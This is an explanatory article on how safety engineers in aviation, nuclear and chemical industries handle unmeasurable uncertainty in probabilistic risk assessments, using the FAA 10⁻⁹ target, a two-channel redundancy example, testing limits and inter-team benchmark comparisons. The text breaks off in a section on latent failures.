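# Handling unmeasured uncertainty in safety assessment: pessimistic assumptions, foreseeable conditions, revision after incidents and multiple analyses

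## What a safety assessment claims and where its uncertainty lies

In a safety assessment, engineers systematically identify the ways a system can cause harm and judge whether each is rare enough for its severity. Regulators require one, in some form, before an airliner, a train or a nuclear plant enters service, and carmakers work to comparable standards. The result often includes a probability, sometimes an extremely small one, and the engineers can seldom say how accurate it is. To handle this uncertainty, they deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, limit the claim to conditions they can foresee, revise the assessment after incidents, and run several different analyses on the same system.

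Civil aviation attaches explicit numbers to these judgements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies large airliners under regulations that include section 25.1309, which covers equipment and systems. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), better known as Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, describes how a manufacturer may show that a design complies. This guidance is not legally binding, so a manufacturer may propose another method.

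### Failure conditions and their allowed probabilities

Engineers classify failure conditions, which are dangerous states of the whole aircraft that one or more failures or errors cause or help to cause. (The FAA's definition also includes harmless states.) Loss of all pitch control is a failure condition, and a seized pump is a failure that matters to the extent that it can contribute to that loss. Analysts also have to consider the phase of flight, the weather and outside events, since losing an instrument in clear air at cruising height may be a nuisance, but losing it while landing in fog may kill everyone on board.

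Assessors go through the aircraft's functions one at a time, ask what would happen if each stopped or malfunctioned, and put every resulting failure condition into one of five severity classes. The more severe the condition, the rarer it has to be.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability, in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
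| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

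"Average probability per flight hour" means the number of times analysts predict the condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Analysts usually calculate the probability for a flight of average length and divide it by the flight's duration. The FAA qualifies every figure in the table with "on the order of", and for the two rarest categories it may accept a result that misses by a factor of three.

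A catastrophic condition must meet other requirements besides a low enough calculated probability. No single failure may cause one, however unlikely that failure is, and the FAA counts as "single" any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. Further rules cover latent failures, which stay undetected until a check or a second failure reveals them. If experience shows that a condition can occur, a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough.

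### Where 10⁻⁹ came from

The figure goes back to Concorde. By the FAA's account, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that severe accidents from such hazards should happen less than once in ten million flight hours in the new aircraft, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

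That was a budget for the whole aircraft. To check it, somebody would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulators found onerous and not very practical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, contains the same derivation but states more openly that the last step, the figure of a hundred conditions, is assumed "arbitrarily". The reasoning is also easy to lose track of. In a mailing-list thread called *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, one contributor half-remembered the number of conditions as ten and wondered whether anyone had ever written it down. A reply quoted a 1982 book, *Systematic Safety* by E. Lloyd and W. Tye, which gives the number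 as a hundred and includes the intention that catastrophic system failures "should virtually never occur in the whole fleet life".

Whether a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour achieves that depends on the fleet. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years would fly 90 million hours in total. Over that time, one failure condition at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring, and a hundred such conditions would produce nine accidents on average. Real designs may be well under the limit for most conditions, and the FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals. Still, the target is a product of three round numbers. If an aircraft had five hundred catastrophic conditions, the same total of 10⁻⁷ would allow only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each.

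The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, and it defends the unchanged values by arguing that systems in service have been acceptably safe. That seems a fair reason to keep them. But the service record reflects the whole safety process, including fail-safe design and a good deal of engineering judgement, so it provides little evidence about whether 10⁻⁹ in particular was the right share.

### A function with two channels

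A small example makes it easier to see what such a number depends on. Suppose two channels carry a function whose loss would be catastrophic. Either channel can do the job alone, each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, every flight lasts one hour, and both channels are working at take-off. If the channels fail independently, the probability of losing both on one flight is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

This beats the target by a factor of ten, and no single failure disables the function. Both claims assume that the two failures are independent. If they aren't, multiplying their probabilities is invalid, and the pair may count as a single failure under the FAA's definition, in which case the design breaks the rule regardless of the calculated probability.

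There is some evidence that assumptions of independence deserve suspicion. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *System Safety Assessment Course* (2008) works through an aircraft system in which one channel failed with a probability of 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. If channels fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is about 9 × 10⁻⁷ for a two-channel system and 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a three-channel one. Investigators who checked the aircraft's in-service record found that several channels failed together far more often than this. The US National Academies likewise warn that when an accident requires two failures at once, assuming independence generally makes it look less likely than it is.

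### Frequency and degree of belief

A manufacturer can measure the 10⁻⁵ failure rate in the example by running many channels and counting the failures. Measuring the 10⁻¹⁰ rate for the loss of both channels is impractical, because one would expect only a single case in ten billion flights. Analysts instead calculate that figure from the measured rates and their assumptions about how the channels are related.

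*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) discusses the difference between frequentist and Bayesian readings of probability. It is a white paper from a French working group on certification, with members from Airbus, Renault, the railway company SNCF and others, within DEEL, a research programme on dependable and explainable machine learning. A frequentist probability describes how often something happens over many repetitions. A Bayesian one can also express how strongly somebody believes something, which lets an analyst apply a failure rate from a familiar setting to a new one. Following a 1992 textbook by A. Villemeur, Delseny and colleagues argue that frequencies are the better choice for events that happen often enough to count, but are useless for very rare ones. The output of a classical assessment is then best understood as an uncertain proposition,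 based partly on component data and partly on the analyst's knowledge.

They recommend the degree-of-belief reading for safety analysis, though they grant that it has its own problems, and they want every assessment to state which reading it uses. The choice matters in practice because, if 10⁻¹⁰ is a degree of belief, two competent analysts can examine the same channels and reach different figures without either having miscounted anything.

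### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Nuclear engineers have a more developed vocabulary for what an analyst may be wrong about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets it out in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017). A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is a calculation of how often a plant will suffer various accidents. The NRC separates the randomness of events, such as when a pump happens to fail, from gaps in what the analysts know, and divides those gaps into three kinds.

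Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers. Suppose the rate of 10⁻⁵ in the two-channel example comes from two failures in 200,000 hours of service. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The calculation squares the rate, so the result for both channels runs from about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, a nearly thousandfold range whose upper end exceeds the target.

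There is a subtler effect as well. The channels are identical, so if the analyst has the rate wrong for one, it is wrong for the other in the same direction. Write λ for the unknown hourly rate. The average probability of losing both channels on a one-hour flight, taken over the analyst's uncertainty, is

E[λ²] = (E[λ])² + Var(λ),

which is larger than the square of the average rate whenever there is any doubt about λ. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ or 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, the average rate is still 10⁻⁵, but the average probability of losing both channels is 1.64 × 10⁻¹⁰. The NRC calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation and tells analysts to account for it where it is significant.

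Model uncertainty is doubt about the form of the analysis, which arises when there are several ways to represent something and none is clearly more correct than the others. One of the NRC's examples is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after they lose cooling. In the two-channel case, multiplying the rates is itself a model, and better data on each channel separately would not show whether it is the right one. The boundary with parameter uncertainty is blurry, as the NRC acknowledges, because changing a parameter can amount to slightly changing the model.

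Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the analysis has left out. Some omissions are deliberate, as when a plant's operators know it has no earthquake analysis, and others have gone unnoticed. The two-channel calculation covers the case in which both channels stop working, but not the case in which one keeps working and sends a wrong command. With two channels in disagreement and no third to break the tie, the aircraft might follow the faulty one, and the probability of that could be much nearer to 10⁻⁵ than to 10⁻¹⁰. The original figure would still be correct for the loss of both channels, but it would not cover every failure that matters. A competent analyst would look for this case, because the FAA's definition of a failure includes malfunction as well as loss. Human error is harder to include. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to the mistakes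 of crews and mechanics, so the figure excludes them and engineers have to deal with them in other ways.

### Four ways of coping

Delseny and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, classical safety assessment does not quantify the uncertainty about the accuracy of its own results. This is too strong for the nuclear industry, where analysts routinely put probability distributions on their failure rates and carry them through to the final figure. The NRC regards the methods for doing so as fairly mature, but says that analysts do not typically treat model and completeness uncertainty so formally. The claim fits aviation better. The FAA says that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and asks manufacturers either to allow for this conservatively or to show that their conclusions would hold despite the uncertainty. Neither option requires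 a stated margin of error on the result.

In place of measurement, according to Delseny and colleagues, engineers have chosen "more pragmatic ways" of dealing with uncertainty. They list four, as examples, in a chapter that they describe as work in progress, and they do not explain how well any of them works or what each is for. Set against the three kinds of uncertainty, the list comes out roughly as follows:

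1. Analysts deliberately bias the assessment towards pessimism. This mainly addresses parameter uncertainty, and model uncertainty too when they pick the harsher of two plausible models.
2. They restrict the goal of the assessment to "foreseeable conditions". This addresses completeness uncertainty, though it does so by shrinking the claim, and whatever lies outside can still happen.
3. They keep revising the assessment in the light of incidents and accidents. This addresses completeness uncertainty above all, because an accident can expose a cause that nobody had listed, and the accumulating hours of service also improve the parameters.
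4. They perform several different analyses on the same system, some working up from failed parts, others down from the failure condition, others looking for shared causes. This addresses model uncertainty and some of the completeness uncertainty, in so far as one method catches what another misses.

Gansch and Adee (2023), two engineers at Bosch, propose a comparable scheme for automated driving in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*. They also count three kinds of uncertainty, but divide them differently, into randomness, known gaps in knowledge, and complete ignorance of something relevant. Their remedies include restricting where the car may drive, observing cars in the field, and redundancy, by which they mean diverse components in the car rather than diverse analyses of it. For complete ignorance, they trust field observation more than redundancy, since designers can build only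 what they know into a system. Unlike the DEEL list, their scheme also includes uncertainty forecasting, in which the developer estimates, before releasing the product, how much uncertainty is left.

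## Why the accuracy of an assessment is hard to measure

Engineers can check a component's failure rate by counting failures, but no test before service could last long enough to check a whole system that should fail less often than once in a billion hours.

### How long a test would take

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. It then has a probability of e^(−λT) of running for T hours without a failure. If λ is so high that this probability falls to 5 per cent, a clean run of T hours is good evidence against it, and statisticians say that the test has ruled out λ with 95 per cent confidence. The shortest test that does so satisfies

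e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For one channel of the two-channel example, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, T is 300,000 hours, which 35 units running day and night would accumulate in a year. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, T is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit. The fleet of a thousand aircraft described earlier would need a thousand years. If it completed its 90 million hours without a failure, that record would rule out only rates above about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 33 times the target. These figures assume no failures. One failure would raise the requirement for 10⁻⁹ per hour from three billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

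Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made this argument about computer programs in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and calculated how long testers would wait on average for the first failure. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with ten thousand copies. Most of the paper explains why the apparent shortcuts fail.

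One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Later bugs cause failures less often, so they take longer to find. Even if the trend continued to the target, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Running the tests faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs rarely. With one input a minute and tests at a thousand times normal speed, finding the last bug would take between 19 and 66 years. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up its tests.

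The other shortcut is redundancy, and Butler and Finelli's argument applies directly to the two-channel example. Suppose a shared flaw makes the channels fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour rather than the 10⁻¹⁰ that independence would give. Testers who ran the pair for a hundred years would have only about an 8 per cent chance of seeing a joint failure. If they saw none and took that as proof of independence, their estimate of the joint failure rate would be a thousand times too low. Butler and Finelli accept independence as a reasonable, though not provable, assumption for physical faults in hardware with separate housings and power supplies, but they reject it for design flaws.

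### Evidence other than testing

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the kinds of prior knowledge that engineers might use to make up the shortfall in test evidence. Its Bayesian version of the testing argument reaches much the same conclusion. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for a billion hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another billion. To claim that much after a short test, the observer must have had most of that confidence before the test began.

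A developer's track record is one possible source of evidence. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n of its past uses, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Even this is generous, because it assumes that someone has established that the ten earlier products reached 10⁻⁹. Mathematical proof is another possible source, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They did not think better statistics would help, because the necessary evidence is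 missing.

Regulators had already adjusted to this difficulty in different ways. The civil aviation standard for software required good development practice but set no numerical limit on the probability of software errors, because its drafters did not trust any method for estimating that probability. Under draft guidance for British nuclear plants, by contrast, assessors should never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant has to be safe even if its software fails that often.

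Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their work eighteen years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the simulation, and the program that marks its answers, could be trusted. They also explained that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone is willing to pay for, and that readers were wrong to credit them with a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and a newer design needed 10⁻⁹.

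### Several teams, one plant

Two assessments of the same risk can be compared with each other even when neither can be checked against the true value. If two teams' figures differ by a factor of 10,000, at least one team is wrong by a factor of 100 or more. Agreement is weaker evidence that the figures are right, because both teams may have used the same data and overlooked the same things.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research body, organised four such comparisons for nuclear plants in the 1980s. They covered system reliability, common cause failures (in which one cause produces several failures), human error and accident sequences, according to Poucet's *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (1991). In the common cause exercise, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the German reactor at Grohnde, according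 to the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*. One participant warned in *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986) that transferring failure data between systems with different degrees of redundancy can easily produce extremely pessimistic results. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human error exercise.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that, in the exercise on systems reliability, the error ranges that individual teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' results. The teams therefore underestimated how far apart their results might be.

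Lauridsen and colleagues were reporting on ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams, from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator, each analysed the same ammonia store. The store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The organisers gave all the teams the same documents, arranged one site visit and circulated the answers to everyone's questions. The teams looked for hazards on their own and also analysed a common set of accidents. Six teams estimated the frequencies of these accidents, while the seventh counted the safety barriers that would have to fail for each to happen.

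The first results differed by up to four orders of magnitude. The organisers looked for the causes, prescribed common values for several plant details, and asked the teams to recalculate.

| Accident | First estimates, per year | Highest ÷ lowest | Estimates with common plant details, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
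| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 50 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 600 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

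Much of the disagreement about pipes came from mundane differences in inputs. One team assumed that the 10-inch pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all year. The teams considered between 10 and 1,000 metres of the pipeline that feeds the store. Some counted valves and flanges while others left them out, and some took different failure rates from the same handbook. Once the organisers had fixed the length of each pipe and its hours of use, the estimates for the 10-inch pipe came within a factor of six of each other.

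For the truck arm, one team split the accident into four causes, among them a truck moving off during unloading and a badly connected flange. It found data for only one cause and guessed the rest, and the guesses made up most of its total. The organisers considered the result exceptionally pessimistic and correctly observed that without it the spread would be within two orders of magnitude, but the exercise doesn't show whether this team's estimate was too high or the others' were too low. The organisers also write that the spread narrowed to one or two orders of magnitude for everything except the truck arm. By their own figures, however, it grew twentyfold for the truck's tank, because one team raised its estimate by a factor of more than 600.

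Estimates of the harm varied too. One team estimated that if a pressurised tank burst in calm weather, the gas would kill 1 per cent of people at a distance of 570 metres, while another put the distance at 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, the teams analysed different events. Some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole tank vanished at once, others that the ammonia stayed inside the outer concrete wall, and one that part of the roof gave way.

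Most of this does not fit neatly under parameter, model or completeness uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues call it "operational" uncertainty, meaning the effect of the analysts' own judgement, habits, deadlines and access to data. They also found, reassuringly, that the six teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed in their first estimates on which accidents were the most and least likely. An assessment may therefore be a decent guide to what to fix first even when its absolute numbers are poor, but this is little help with aviation's 10⁻⁹, which is an absolute number.

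The estimates in a recent nuclear exercise were much closer together, but its participants had agreed on far more in advance. *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes how six organisations modelled the same simplified digital protection system, which shuts down a reactor and starts its emergency cooling. (PSA is another name for PRA, and I&C stands for instrumentation and control.) The organisations all used the same invented failure data, and their final estimates of the probability that the shutdown signal fails ranged from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴.

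Results varied extremely in the first comparison because the participants made different choices about which components could fail from a common cause. They agreed on a shared definition so that this difference would not hide the others. Comparing models also exposed plain mistakes, such as reading a failure rate per hour as a probability per demand. Most of the remaining gap came from sixteen identical input modules, which could fail together in more combinations than the software could handle. Two organisations used a simplification that made their contribution about ten times larger than in the other models.

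### What an uncertainty distribution covers

Nuclear analysts usually quantify parameter uncertainty with a calculation that is easy to follow on the two-channel example:

1. The analyst replaces each uncertain input with a probability distribution. Say the failure rate of a channel has a median of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 3 × 10⁻⁵, with a lognormal shape, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve.
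2. A computer draws one value at random from the distribution and uses it for both channels, which accounts for the state-of-knowledge correlation.
3. It calculates the probability of losing both channels from the drawn value, here by squaring it.
4. It repeats this thousands of times, and the results form a distribution for the answer.

This example is simple enough to solve exactly. The median is 10⁻¹⁰, the mean is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 90 per cent of the results lie between 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

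Even the upper end of the range meets the 10⁻⁹ target, but each of those thousands of runs multiplies the failure probabilities of the two channels, which is valid only if the channels fail independently. If one channel failure in a hundred came from a cause that also disables the other channel, the probability of losing both would be about 10⁻⁷, more than a hundred times the top of the range. More runs would not reveal this, because they use the same formula with different inputs.

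The analyst can add the shared cause to the model and give its share of failures a distribution of its own. Part of the model uncertainty then becomes parameter uncertainty, at the price of a new input for which data are scarce. Alternatively, the analyst can give each model a weight. With 99 per cent confidence in independence and 1 per cent in the shared cause, the average probability is

0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹,

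which misses the target. The 1 per cent doubt supplies about nine-tenths of the total, and it is a judgement for which no component test provides a value.

Completeness uncertainty is even harder to quantify, since nobody can assign a distribution to an event that is missing from the list. The ASSURANCE organisers set out to study all three kinds of uncertainty but could quantify only parameter uncertainty. The teams' models contained such different events that the organisers could not run them on the same inputs to see how much of the disagreement came from the models themselves. This makes the narrow error ranges of the 1980s less surprising, because a team's range reflects the uncertainty it included in its own model, while the spread between teams also includes differences in what they chose to model.

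Outside the nuclear industry, even the parameter calculation is less common. In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed treating an accident's frequency as a distribution and updating it as data arrive. More than three decades later, Pasman and Rogers found in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?* that the chemical industry was still reluctant to do this and that its risk studies seldom gave ranges of inaccuracy.

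Some researchers have tried to quantify confidence in the whole safety argument. Experts score its parts, such as staff competence and tool quality, and a formula combines the scores. Pasman and Rogers describe how Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested twelve such techniques and, for each one, constructed a case in which it gave an implausible answer. The techniques may still help people organise their doubts, but their output is hardly a measurement of accuracy.

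### Predictions against experience

Engineers can compare predictions with results when failures are frequent. Littlewood and Strigini describe how analysts run several reliability models on one program's failure record, see which has predicted well so far, and rely on it for the next period. This works for modest reliabilities. Telephone exchanges are an example with a more demanding requirement. The Bell system's switches in the United States reportedly met their limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

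The best-known test of an independence prediction is an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of them, so two typical versions, if independent, would fail on the same input about once in two million. The versions failed together much more often than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. The aircraft system in the R.G.W. Cherry & Associates course showed the same pattern. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this happens even with separate teams because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

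Butler and Finelli caution that researchers in such experiments have to use fairly unreliable programs to observe any joint failures. The researchers can therefore show that an independence model is wrong, but never that it is right for a system at 10⁻⁹.

Service experience has the same asymmetry. A failure condition with a true rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour has a 99 per cent chance of never occurring in the thousand-aircraft fleet's 90 million hours. The chance is 91 per cent at 10⁻⁹ and 41 per cent at 10⁻⁸, which is a hundred times the rate the analysts calculated.

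## How pessimistic assumptions are built into an assessment

Engineers who cannot measure how wrong an assessment is can still influence the direction of the error. They make pessimistic assumptions, deliberately choosing inputs or models worse than their best estimate so that the result should overstate the risk. Most call this being "conservative".

The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide that the British nuclear industry wrote for its analysts, uses a radiation dose to illustrate how pessimistic assumptions can compensate for an oversight. An analyst's best estimate of a worker's dose in an accident might be 15 millisieverts (mSv), while the conservatively assessed dose is 60 mSv. If the analyst has overlooked something that triples the dose, the true figure is 45 mSv, which is still below the assessed dose. If the oversight multiplies the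 dose by five, the true figure is 75 mSv and the assessment is too low.

The term "best estimate" can refer to the mean, the median or the mode (the most likely value), which differ when a distribution is lopsided. In the lognormal distribution used earlier for a channel's failure rate, the mode is 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the median 10⁻⁵ and the mean 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who enters the mode as a neutral choice is therefore using a failure rate about half the mean. The Safety Directors Forum prefers the mean, which takes the high values in the tail into account.

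Analysts also make pessimistic assumptions to save work. If a laboratory holds many sealed radioactive sources of different strengths, it is quicker to treat them all as equal to the strongest. The Safety Directors Forum recommends this where it causes no trouble later, but wants analysts to label such assumptions. Someone who later needs to make the assessment less pessimistic can then tell which assumptions were made for convenience and are safe to remove. Those that cover a real doubt have to stay until somebody resolves it.

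### Failure rates and assumptions that nobody can validate

Component failure rates are the most obvious place to be pessimistic. The FAA tells manufacturers to allow for imprecise rates "in a conservative way that does not compromise safety", and leaves the method to them. In the two-channel example, an analyst might triple both rates to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The probability of losing both channels on a one-hour flight becomes

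(3 × 10⁻⁵)² = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which still meets the target of 10⁻⁹. With rates of 10⁻⁴, it becomes 10⁻⁸ and the design fails. The break-even rate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Since the calculation squares the rate, a design that beats its target by a factor of ten can absorb an error of only about three in its inputs.

The FAA may accept a result that misses the target by a factor of three, and occasionally by more, partly because so many details of the method affect very small probabilities. This leeway counteracts pessimistic assumptions. If an analyst triples both rates, the result becomes nine times worse, but relying on the leeway reduces that margin to a factor of three.

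When an assumption matters a great deal but cannot be validated, perhaps because the technology is new, the FAA lets the manufacturer either build "extra conservatism" into the analysis or the design, or show that the uncertainty does not change the conclusion. For failure rates, the manufacturer can often do the latter by collecting more data. In the earlier example, two failures in 200,000 hours allowed a result as high as 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, slightly over the target. Twenty failures in two million hours give the same average rate, but the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The result is then at most 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the design meets the target across the whole interval.

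Independence is much harder to handle this way. If a fraction β of one channel's failures also disables the other, the probability of losing both is roughly

10⁻¹⁰ + β × 10⁻⁵,

and it stays below 10⁻⁹ only if β is less than 9 × 10⁻⁵, or about one failure in 11,000. No plausible amount of component testing would establish that. Pessimistic failure rates do not help either, since the analyst could triple both and still leave out the shared cause. The caution would have to go into the design, for instance through a third channel that works on a different principle.

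### Failures assumed to happen

The ban on catastrophic single failures is based on a pessimistic assumption that doesn't require a failure rate. The FAA tells analysts to assume that any single element, component or connection fails during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and then to consider further failures on the same flight. If both channels depended on one shaft that breaks once in 10¹² hours, the design would be unacceptable even though the shaft's failure rate would be a thousand times lower than the numerical target.

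The rule excepts failures that any knowledgeable and experienced person would unequivocally agree will not happen. Manufacturers may not use a probability, however small, to argue for this exception. The rule therefore protects well against errors in failure rates, but less well against errors in the list of parts, because an analyst has to recognise that the channels share the shaft before assuming that it breaks.

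Analysts make pessimistic assumptions about the effects of failures when they cannot examine every part. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they trace the ways each part can fail up to the consequences for the system. Modern electronics contain too many parts to analyze completely this way, so analysts often treat a whole unit as a functional block. They may then know how often the unit fails but not how often it fails in the dangerous way. One remedy the FAA suggests is to assume that every failure mode causes the failure condition under study.

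Suppose a unit fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour, and engineers believe that about a tenth of these failures would produce a hazardous wrong command. Their best estimate for the hazardous condition is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is at the limit for that class. If they count every failure as hazardous, the rate is 10⁻⁶ and the unit fails the assessment. The manufacturer can then study the unit in more detail to justify a lower share, or change the design so that a wrong command does less harm. The pessimistic assumption covers uncertainty about the share of failures that are hazardous, but it may not cover an effect that nobody thought of, such as an intermittent fault that escapes a monitor, because that effect may belong to a different failure condition.

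The FAA applies a similar default to warnings. If losing a warning would leave the crew unaware of a failure they need to act on, analysts should class that loss as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

### Exposure, environment and protective features

Averaging over a flight can make a brief danger look small. For example, a failure condition that matters only at landing might have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight on an aircraft whose flights last ten hours. Dividing by ten gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which would pass. But for conditions tied to one phase of flight, the FAA tells analysts to divide by one hour regardless of the flight's length, so the result is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and the design fails.

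When an aircraft is designed to land in fog, the FAA usually sets the probability of fog to 1. So if losing an instrument is catastrophic only in fog, and one landing in a hundred takes place in fog, an analyst usually can't divide the risk by a hundred. The FAA does accept lower probabilities for some other conditions.

Analysts can also be pessimistic by ignoring things that would reduce the harm. In a nuclear plant, they might assume that radioactive material escapes from a vessel straight into the open air, although it would first have to get through a thick wall. The Safety Directors Forum considers this assumption excessive if the accident would leave the wall intact, and advises analysts to include the wall's effect unless they have great difficulty showing that it would reduce the release.

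Aviation assessments can give the crew a surprising amount of credit. If pilots can recognise a failure and the necessary response doesn't overload them, the FAA allows analysts to assume that the response succeeds, which sets the probability of crew error to zero. A failure that occurs 10⁻⁶ times per hour and is catastrophic only if the crew does not respond then adds nothing to the total. If crews miss one case in a thousand, it adds 10⁻⁹ per hour, the entire allowance for a catastrophic condition. The FAA does ask specialists to review such actions, sometimes in a simulator, and to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, which may well catch the worst cases. Still, an assessment can combine pessimistic assumptions about hardware with optimistic ones about people, and readers can't tell from the final figure alone which had the larger effect.

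### One case to stand for many

Engineers often analyse a single "bounding" case that is at least as bad as all the others, instead of analysing every variation of an accident. The more unusual the worst case is, the more pessimistic this becomes. The Safety Directors Forum describes 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste whose average activity was 0.3 gigabecquerels (GBq). Ninety-nine per cent were at or below 3.4 GBq, but the highest reached 29 GBq, about a hundred times the average.

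If a consignment of 3.4 GBq would give a worker 19 mSv in an accident, one of 29 GBq would give about 160 mSv. Using the highest value for the whole store may impose expensive protection on thousands of packages that do not need it, while using the 99th percentile leaves out a hundred packages that need protection. The Safety Directors Forum's solution is to treat the top 1 per cent as a separate bounding case, with extra protection if staff can identify the packages. If they can't, the analyst can still multiply the accident's frequency by 1 per cent for that group.

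A bounding case also has to cover accidents that become possible only under more extreme conditions. A more radioactive liquid gives a higher dose if it leaks, and up to a point the analyst can scale up the calculated dose. Beyond that point, the liquid may heat itself enough to cause accidents that a cooler liquid could not. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect. It is one of the strongest reasons for pessimistic assumptions, because an analysis based on average liquid would omit those accidents.

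### A hidden failure in one channel

So far, both channels in the running example have been working at take-off. Now suppose the second is a standby whose failure remains latent until a mechanic tests it, once every 100 flight hours. The standby's time at risk is then up to 100 flight hours, rather than the one-hour flight, because it may have failed shortly after the last test.

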